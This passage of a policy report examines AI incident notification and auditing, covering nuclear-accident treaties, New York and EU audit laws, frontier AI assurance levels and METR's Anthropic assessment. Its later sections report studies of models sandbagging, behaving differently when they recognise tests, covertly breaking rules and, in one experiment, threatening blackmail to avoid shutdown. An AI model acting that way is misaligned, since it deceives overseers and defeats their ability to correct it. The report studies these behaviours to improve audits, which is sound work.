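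The objection is largely right, though it slightly understates what the federal government knows. Anthropic briefed the White House in October, and California can forward the incident reports it receives. But SB 53 requires neither, and its definitions exclude most of what happened in 2026. An American official on the alert line would therefore depend on the company that had caused the problem to volunteer information.

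### The nuclear accident convention

States already have a treaty for warning one another about nuclear accidents. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. Two days later, monitors at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected radioactive material on a worker's shoes, and Swedish scientists traced it to the Soviet Union. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening. That September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, to which the United States, China and Russia all belong.

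The Convention requires a state to report an accident at a civilian or military nuclear facility if the accident has released radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another state's radiological safety. States may report accidents with nuclear weapons, but they are not required to.

The state must immediately notify the countries that may be affected, either directly or through the IAEA, and tell them the nature, time and location of the accident. It must then supply whatever it knows about the following:

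- the facility and the likely cause
- the amount, composition and height of the release
- the weather and water conditions that will carry the material
- radiation measurements, and how the release is likely to develop
- the protective measures taken or planned outside the site

The state must update this information as the situation changes and answer reasonable requests for more. Each party also names a contact point, and the IAEA keeps its own available at all hours. The Convention provides for no inspections or penalties, so it depends on governments expecting that others would find out about an accident they didn't report.

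That expectation is reasonable for radiation because wind carries radioactive particles across borders, instruments can detect tiny amounts, and the mixture of isotopes indicates what kind of facility the particles came from. A state may still deny responsibility despite this evidence. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. Russia denied that the plant was responsible. Because the levels in Europe were too low to endanger health, it was also arguable whether the Convention required a notice.

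Negotiators could copy much of this design for AI. A clause might read: "Each party will notify the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI system developed under its jurisdiction has entered, or is likely to enter, a computer system in the other's territory without permission." If Australia and the United States had had such an agreement, it would have covered the entry into the Australian Medicare service, even though that entry apparently exposed no patient's records. The parties could also agree in advance on what each notice should contain, including the time, the systems affected, whether the model is still active and how to stop it.

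A neighbouring state has no equivalent of the radiation monitors at Forsmark to give it independent evidence of an AI incident. A victim may notice a break-in without being able to tell whether a person or an AI model was responsible, or in which country the model was running. If a model deceives its developer's monitoring system inside the company, the only traces may be in the developer's own logs. Anthropic found its three July cases by reading its own test records. An AI alert agreement would therefore need domestic laws that make developers keep such logs, search them regularly and report what they find.

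## Legally required audits of hiring tools and online platforms

An outside auditor could check whether developers keep and search such logs. Two laws show what can happen when audits of algorithms are compulsory. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, which published their first reports in late 2024.

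### Bias audits in New York

Many employers use software to score or rank job applicants. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may use certain such tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring* explains that the auditor must not have worked on the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor. Auditors do not need the city's approval.

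The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the women's impact ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

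American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The tool in the example would have to select at least 40 women to reach 0.8. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish the 0.6 and keep using the tool, though it would risk a claim under other discrimination laws.

The ratio is a narrow measure. A tool that chose applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1, although it would be useless for finding good employees, and the audits do not have to cover age or disability. Employers may also pool their data with others that use the same tool, which can hide a bad result. Suppose the employer in the example pools its data with nine others of the same size:

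| | Women selected | Men selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Nine other employers | 405 of 900 | 450 of 900 | 0.90 |
| All ten together | 435 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 0.87 |

### Why a missing audit did not prove a violation

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as a job applicant would, for up to 30 minutes each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

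Wright and colleagues explain why nobody could conclude that about 95% of the employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score 40% of the weight, and an interview and a written test 30% each, must commission an audit. An employer using the same software doesn't have to if it gives the score and the interview 35% each and the test 30%.

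Outsiders can't see these weights. An employer that hasn't published an audit might not use such a tool, or it might have decided that the law doesn't cover it, never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might also have commissioned an audit and kept the results private. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that the public can't tell a violation from an exemption. Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

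The published results also looked better than expected. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many, and perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a financial reason to withhold a bad result. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, but their data fit that explanation.

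### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One test caller was advised to send the complaint to the employer accused of the violation (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). Complaints are also a poor basis for enforcing this law because applicants often don't know that software has scored them.

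The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving the auditors' independence, the quality of the audits, the data and the way companies posted the results. They remain potential violations because the department declined to investigate them all fully. Neither review covered employers that had published nothing.

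The department cited limited resources. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations but refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. The Comptroller concluded that the law allowed the department to investigate on its own initiative but that it rarely did, whereas Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave it no such power. Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained money, staff and technical skill, and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority.

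### How the European audits work

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission decides which platforms and search engines must be audited by designating those that at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, use each month. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that Amazon and Zalando have lost court challenges to their designation, though both have appealed. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so OpenAI will have to commission audits too.

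Article 37 of the Act requires an audit at least once a year. The platform chooses the auditor and, as Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) confirms, pays for the work. As safeguards, the Act bars an auditor from auditing a platform to which it sold other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, accepting a fee that depends on the result, or auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

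Auditors of online platforms have a right to see all relevant data, enter the platform's premises and have their questions answered. Auditors of hiring tools in New York usually have far less access, because employers rent the tools from vendors and often can't see the training data or inner workings themselves.

For each legal duty, the European auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If an opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend improvements, and the platform has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't. The platform then publishes the audit and its response, but may leave out confidential details.

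### What the European auditors reported

The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds, including the firm's own audits. The share of positive opinions rose from 72% in 2024 to 79% in 2025, and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%.

The overall verdicts look much worse because one failed duty is normally enough for a negative verdict. In 2025, 19 of the 23 services received one. If a platform had 50 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each, it would pass them all only about 5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰). A foreign government that read only the overall verdict could not tell a platform that answered some complaints late from one that ignored its most serious risks.

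Auditors were most critical where the law's requirements are specific. When a user reports illegal content, the platform must promptly tell the user what it decided and how to appeal, and 43% of the 2025 opinions on this duty were negative. The duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to children or elections, is much vaguer. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) found that the first auditors mostly checked whether platforms had a documented process for assessing these risks, and seldom checked how well platforms had assessed them.

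Some auditors limited their role further. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, reports that EY's agreement with Meta excluded opinions on what the law means. EY therefore used the wording of the law as its standard, sometimes supplemented by Meta's own definitions. In its audit of YouTube, EY gave no assurance on the design or operation of the algorithms, although how platforms recommend videos and posts is a major source of the risks the Act is meant to reduce. Zornetta (2026) examined the first nineteen reports and found significant problems even in how auditors verified the simpler transparency duties.

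The improvement in 2025 may therefore be partly due to better paperwork. The civil-rights organisation Liberties compared the platforms' first two sets of risk reports and found no meaningful progress in how they described and addressed threats to elections and public debate.

### Audit opinions and the Commission's findings

The Commission also investigates platforms itself, but its findings often can't be used to test the audits, because many auditors decline to judge any duty the Commission is already investigating. In the first round, EY gave no opinion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok.

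The Commission's own cases are at different stages. Meta settled one by agreeing to legally binding commitments, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The finding against Meta on scam advertisements is preliminary, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*. The finding against TikTok is also preliminary, and the company called it "entirely meritless", according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*. The Commission has fined X and AliExpress.

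| Platform | Auditor's opinion | Commission's action |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | EY, 2024: no opinion on several duties about reporting illegal content, handling complaints and assessing risk | Preliminary findings on reporting and complaints in October 2025, then binding commitments in November 2026; preliminary finding on scam advertisements in December 2026 |
| TikTok | KPMG, 2024: no opinion on assessing and reducing systemic risk | Preliminary finding in February 2026 that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risks of addictive design |
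| X | FTI, 2024: negative on assessing and reducing systemic risk. BDO, 2025: no conclusion on duties under investigation | Fine of €120 million in December 2025 for deceptive design and poor transparency; systemic risk still under investigation at that time |
| AliExpress | KPMG, 2024: no opinion on systemic risk. FTI, 2026: safeguards against illegal and unsafe goods not shown to be effective enough | Fine of €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods |

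In these cases, auditors mostly gave no opinion where an independent one would have been most useful, though they did not clear platforms that the Commission later criticised. FTI's view of AliExpress agrees with the Commission's, but the investigation had been public since at least 2024, so FTI knew which issues to examine.

Auditors defend their refusals by saying that the Commission may have evidence they haven't seen. Deloitte gave this reason in 2026 when it excluded seven risks from its audit of the shopping site Shein (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that permits auditors to refuse on these grounds, and points out that EY said Meta had cooperated fully. An auditor can always give an opinion on the evidence it has and say what it lacks. Albert suspects that the firms are more worried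 about liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

FTI Consulting's audit of X shows that an auditor can reach conclusions about a company while the Commission is investigating it. FTI found that X had not properly examined how its recommendations, advertising and content moderation affected systemic risks. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not produce it. The company refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's investigation, and then hired a different auditor, BDO. By KPMG's count, BDO's report contained no negative opinion on any individual duty.

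The Commission's decision against X shows how much a more determined examination can find. *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) explains that officials calculated that X's staff spent an average of only 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each account that applied for a blue "verified" checkmark. *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026) reports that the Commission also used X's internal documents and evidence from civil-society groups. An auditor with Article 37's right to data could probably have calculated the review times too.

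### What a better law could fix

The easiest problem for lawmakers to fix is that companies decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Lawmakers can base coverage on something a regulator can check, such as the number of users. Alternatively, New York could require every large employer to declare whether it uses hiring software and how much weight it gives the results. Failing to file a declaration would be a violation, and investigators could check declarations against employers' records to find false ones.

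Narrow metrics can also be partly fixed. New York could add tests for age and disability, or require a minimum result. Illinois has gone further by prohibiting employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, regardless of audit results, as National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains.

Vague standards are harder to improve. New York has a precise measure, though it misses a lot. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules still leave auditors to decide how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Regulators could settle much of this in advance. The EU has a broad duty that auditors are reluctant to interpret, and it would be harder to make precise because there is no agreed measure of a platform's effect on elections. If regulators chose a convenient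 number, platforms would work to improve that number, whether or not their effect on elections changed.

A law could also make auditors less dependent on their clients by having the regulator assign them and pay them from a fund that all the companies pay into. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a similar system on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where they assigned auditors at random, paid them centrally and had some of their readings checked. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Measuring pollution is easier than judging systemic risk, so the gain might be smaller for platforms, or for frontier AI developers that choose their own evaluators. The EU could take a smaller step by forbidding auditors to leave duties that are under investigation out of their audits.

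Legislators can fund skilled inspectors, although passing a law doesn't create them. The largest platforms already pay the Commission a yearly fee for their supervision. National regulators depend on their own governments. Scott (2026), in *The EU’s Online Safety Moonshot Is Losing Altitude*, reports that several countries, including Poland and France, were slow to give these regulators the necessary powers, in some cases for lack of public money.

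### The case for imperfect audits

Defenders of these laws argue that even weak audits create records and train people to do better ones. The European reports show some of the standards platforms set for themselves. Facebook, for instance, considers 72 hours a "timely" period for handling a complaint, and regulators and users can now dispute that standard. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* uses the reports to compare how platforms let influencers label paid posts.

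New York's law created work for a new profession, auditors of hiring tools. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software their company built for these audits. They also identify problems with the law's data requirements, demographic categories and metrics, so that other cities can avoid them. They sell auditing services, so they benefit when such laws spread, but they also have first-hand experience of the practical difficulties.

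Records can become more useful as they accumulate. In the Commission's case on scam advertisements, the risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four yearly risk reports, according to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). No single report could have shown that pattern. Meta wrote the reports itself, but the Digital Services Act required them.

This argument is persuasive as long as the records remain available and comparable. In 2026 Meta merged its risk reports for Facebook and Instagram and changed how it ranks risks, while TikTok, Shein and others also changed their methods. The EU could prevent much of this by prescribing a fixed format. New York has no central archive of audits. One employer there took down a report showing impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and the public can still read it because others had saved a copy.

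## Audits of frontier AI developers

New York City requires companies to have their automated hiring tools independently audited, and the European Union requires the same of large online platforms. Audits of frontier AI developers are still mostly voluntary, so the developer can negotiate over what the auditor examines and what the public can read. A foreign government relying on such an audit needs to know how much the auditor saw and how much the auditor accepted from the company without checking.

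*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for auditing frontier AI developers that depends on giving auditors deep access to non-public information. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from more auditing, though the paper openly describes what audits would miss.

### From contract to published opinion

Suppose a developer claims to test every new model for help with biological weapons before employees outside the research team can use it. If the developer's contract with the auditor limits the audit to the public chatbot, the auditor could confirm the claim for the chatbot and never learn of a more powerful model that engineers use in-house. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness" and recommend that auditors examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes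 decisions.

Auditors need access to the model, including a version without safety filters, because the filters might fail or someone who steals the model might remove them. They also need test logs and records of releases and chip use. To protect secrets, auditors can work on the company's premises or on monitored laptops, and access to the most sensitive material can be limited to part of the team. The company should not be able to watch the auditors' tests, because it could then train the model on the questions.

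Once the auditor has access, it asks the model its own biology questions and repeats a sample of the company's tests to check whether the company reported them accurately. Ideally, it writes down the pass mark before seeing any results. It also interviews staff, since logs rarely show how people actually make decisions. If company policy lets the head of safety delay a release, the auditor can ask when that last happened and compare the answer with the release records.

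Before an audit report is published, the company reads a draft, corrects factual errors and asks the auditor to remove secrets. A company could use this review to soften the conclusions, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record its objections and send unresolved disputes to arbitration. If a company refuses access without good reason, they think the auditor should count the refusal against the company.

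The final opinion describes what the auditor examined, what it left out, how confident it is and why. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report. The public would get a summary, with the auditor's confirmation that the summary is fair.

Auditors can also do a more limited audit by reviewing a report that the company has written about itself. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave redacted and unredacted drafts of its report to METR, the evaluator that later investigated the Hugging Face break-in. METR could then judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low. METR acknowledged that its methods would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

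### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who spends three weeks with a model and one who spends three years inside the company may both report that they found no serious problem. To distinguish such reports, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much trust an audit's conclusion deserves and what deception the audit could miss. Each column in the table adds to the access listed in the columns to its left.

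| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Usually a few weeks | At least several months | Several years, ongoing | Continuous |
| Access | Several versions of one system, their written reasoning, control over safety filters; a few internal documents | Some of the numbers behind the model's answers; sample logs; compute records; safety documents; staff in many departments | All models in full, including weights; detailed logs; authority to examine anything of concern | Logs that reveal tampering; training data; company sites at short notice |
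| Methods | Private tests for dangerous abilities; brief attempts to defeat safeguards; a few interviews | Repeating some company tests; comparing decisions with policy; targeted attacks on safeguards | Automated monitoring of models and compute; reviewing major decisions as they happen | Checks on the chips themselves; several separate audit teams; unannounced inspections; attacks on the verification tools |
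| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Negligence; practice that departs from policy; selective reporting of good results | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs, as far as the equipment allows |
| Cannot detect | Abilities that need skilled prompting; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Extremely sophisticated deception that corrupts the monitoring or involves several parties | Entirely new evasion methods; chips altered before delivery; unknown flaws in cryptographic tools |
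| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as of January 2026 | Achievable now | Early to mid-2026, with investment | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The costs are rough estimates, and the dates for the two highest levels assume that significant investment begins soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend limited assurance as the minimum for frontier AI and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

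Only AAL-4 is labeled "treaty-grade", because the three lower levels each depend on some honesty from the company or the people around it. If a developer trained a secret model on an undisclosed cluster, an AAL-1 auditor, who takes the company's statements largely at face value, would not know to ask about the cluster. An AAL-2 auditor would check a sample of compute records, but the company chooses which records exist. An AAL-3 auditor would see all the records and monitor the systems continuously, so the company would have to corrupt the monitoring itself to hide the model. AAL-3 still depends on the monitoring working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent.

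An AAL-4 auditor assumes that a rich and determined company is trying to cheat. The auditor would therefore check the logs against evidence from the chips, such as hardware attestation (a signed statement from a chip about the software it is running), and take some hardware apart to look for tampering. Several teams that share no staff or tools would work separately, so that a company could not succeed by corrupting just one of them.

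For an investor in the same country, AAL-3 may well be enough, because a company that falsifies records on that scale risks prosecution. A rival government has to consider that the developer's home government might know about the secret model and help hide it, and an AAL-3 audit could miss such collusion between several parties. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that verifying any American-Chinese agreement on safety standards may require AAL-4, which they judged infeasible when they wrote.

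### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, shows how deep an auditor's access can be in practice. Anthropic had invited the nonprofit to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. If the effect is large, dangerous abilities could appear sooner than regulators expect. METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

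According to METR, as quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing and training efficiency, staff surveys, and internal analyses of the question METR was studying. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees on topics agreed in advance. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive. The two Anthropic employees who worked most closely with METR also collected data and did analysis for the project. METR therefore had far more evidence than other outsiders, but Anthropic produced much of it.

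METR's main measurement used an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. For Anthropic's models, the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After weighing all its evidence, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

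METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the current acceleration. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with much uncertainty. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees using the newest internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, because they had answered quickly and a company does not speed up as much as each person's tasks do. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the gain, and that further automation could make its estimate too low.

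METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, and the conclusions did depend on it. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. But in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

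Earlier redactions had mattered much less. METR's Lucas Sato wrote that the redactions in its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 did not affect the conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report explicitly noted. In the November assessment, METR asked about something closer to the companies' most valuable secrets. Deeper access gave METR a better answer, but outsiders could see less of the evidence for it.

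METR also checked Anthropic's public account of how much AI had sped up its research. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said its research was significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic's "less than two" and METR's "two" are not directly comparable, because Anthropic compared its speed with that of a hypothetical company without AI, while METR's headline estimate compares October 2026 with earlier years.

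METR had already criticised Anthropic's reporting on the subject in May, when it found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey (METR, 2026). Outside readers could have noticed weak reasoning in either report, but only someone with internal data could show that the August report understated the facts.

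The work resembles an AAL-2 audit in length and access, but it addressed one question about research speed rather than the company's safety practices as a whole. METR was still working on the assessment when Anthropic announced a separate, wider form of access on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may publish without Anthropic's approval, and it can redact only limited categories of information, including customer data and some details of model design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that other evaluators have less freedom, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, which does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

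Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", in comments collected by Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners. Bank examiners also answer to a public authority, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

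### Rules in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington

The European Union has the clearest legal power to examine a model without the developer's invitation. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents are not enough to determine whether it complies with the law. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent experts. It may request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses access risks the same maximum fine as one that gives false information. The information requests of August 2026 could therefore lead to compulsory tests if the replies are inadequate.

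The AI Office has few people for such work. It reported a little over 125 staff in 2025, and many of them handle research funding, innovation policy and other parts of the Act. It relies partly on outsiders, including METR, for technical assistance. The Act concentrates on models that developers place on the European market, so the Office may struggle to demand access to a model that a company uses only internally. Anthropic used several of the models METR studied in this way.

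California has begun to regulate auditors without requiring developers to hire them. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Both laws concern audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). That would probably include an audit of whether a developer follows its SB 53 safety framework, but it might not include an audit of whether the developer keeps a purely voluntary promise, so unregistered firms could perhaps still perform the latter.

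Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains how the two laws fit together. From January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or conducts these audits in California to register with the state. Registered auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for ten years. They may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, was materially responsible for the audited matter at the company. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organizations", which the state designates using set criteria.

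One of the laws gives developers some reason to volunteer, because an audit can help reduce their liability for harm. Newsom's executive order later in September brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of stationing the verification organisations inside frontier companies. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed them because it feared that a Californian system would conflict with national and international standards still being prepared.

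At the federal level, the main commitment is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now agreed on dates for carrying it out, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
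- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to finish the standards that the auditors might apply. The auditors have no deadline for completing their work, and the listed commitments do not specify what they may see or what they will publish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a three-week test of one chatbot. A foreign government would learn much more from the contract than from the announcement of an auditor's name.

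### What model evaluations can support

Even an auditor with generous access has to interpret test results. If a model writes working attack software under realistic conditions, the auditor has good evidence of that ability. Failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because it might succeed at other tasks or with different instructions and tools.

A simple calculation shows how little a clean result can exclude. Suppose a model fails a task in all of n independent attempts. The highest success rate p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

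(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is roughly 3/n.

If all 300 of an auditor's attempts fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a criminal who made 10,000 attempts would expect about 100 successes. This assumes that the criminal prompts the model no better than the auditor did, which may be wrong.

Some models might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues, many of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether auditors would notice. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did worse when they appeared to be under evaluation. A second team could not reliably identify which ones. Studying only the models' answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. The experimenters had built in the sandbagging, so the result measures how well auditors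 detect it but not how common it is.

Tests also become less useful once a model solves every task, because the auditor can't tell how far its ability exceeds what the test measures. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have reached that point, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company then has to rely on weaker evidence, such as surveys of its own staff.

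An evaluator limited to public products can get a correct result and still miss the models that matter most, as estimates of Anthropic's progress show. The company estimated its acceleration at 1.7 for the documentation of its Haiku 5.5 model. METR got 1.9 after including newer models that the public could not use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three recent models of this kind, which finished training between July and October 2026.

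Small changes to a released product can also invalidate an auditor's conclusion, for example when a developer connects a model to the internet, loosens a filter or routes some customers to a different version. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift.

Models can also often tell when they are being tested. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to judge which were tests. Given one random example of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%. Some test transcripts are easy to recognise because they look artificial, so better-designed tests should lower the model's score.

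*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found evidence that models can behave differently when they recognise a test. The study examined whether training could stop models from secretly breaking rules. Across 26 evaluations, OpenAI's o3 model did so 13% of the time before the training and 0.4% afterwards. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. Covert rule-breaking fell when the researchers made models more aware of this and rose when they made them less aware. The researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

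The error could be large. Imagine a model that misbehaves in 10% of cases when it believes the situation is real and in 1% when it suspects a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, an auditor will measure

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%.

If the model rarely mistakes real use for a test, its rate of misconduct in real use will be close to 10%. In March 2026, METR (2026) raised a similar concern that Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened the results of Anthropic's tests.

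Evaluations can also exaggerate danger. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 report in which the UK's AI Security Institute criticised many tests of scheming for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. In one Anthropic experiment, a model threatened to reveal a fictional employee's affair to avoid being switched off, but the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and closed off the model's other options. The Anthropic researchers defended such experiments as a way to discover what a model might do. An auditor could cite the result as proof that the behaviour is possible, but would need a different test that included ordinary conditions for comparison to estimate how often it happens.

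### Deeper access, repeated tests and monitoring

Deeper access helps with several of these problems. Taylor and colleagues had their best results when they trained the suspect models further, because a single correct worked example was often enough to bring out the hidden ability. An auditor who can only send questions to a model can't train it this way. Auditors can also read a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, although that reasoning may not include everything that influences the model.

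For its GPT-5 evaluation, METR (2025) reviewed such reasoning and asked OpenAI to complete a checklist of assurances about matters that could make the results misleading. The checklist makes the test's assumptions explicit, but the answers come from OpenAI itself, so they are of limited use to a government that suspects the company of lying.

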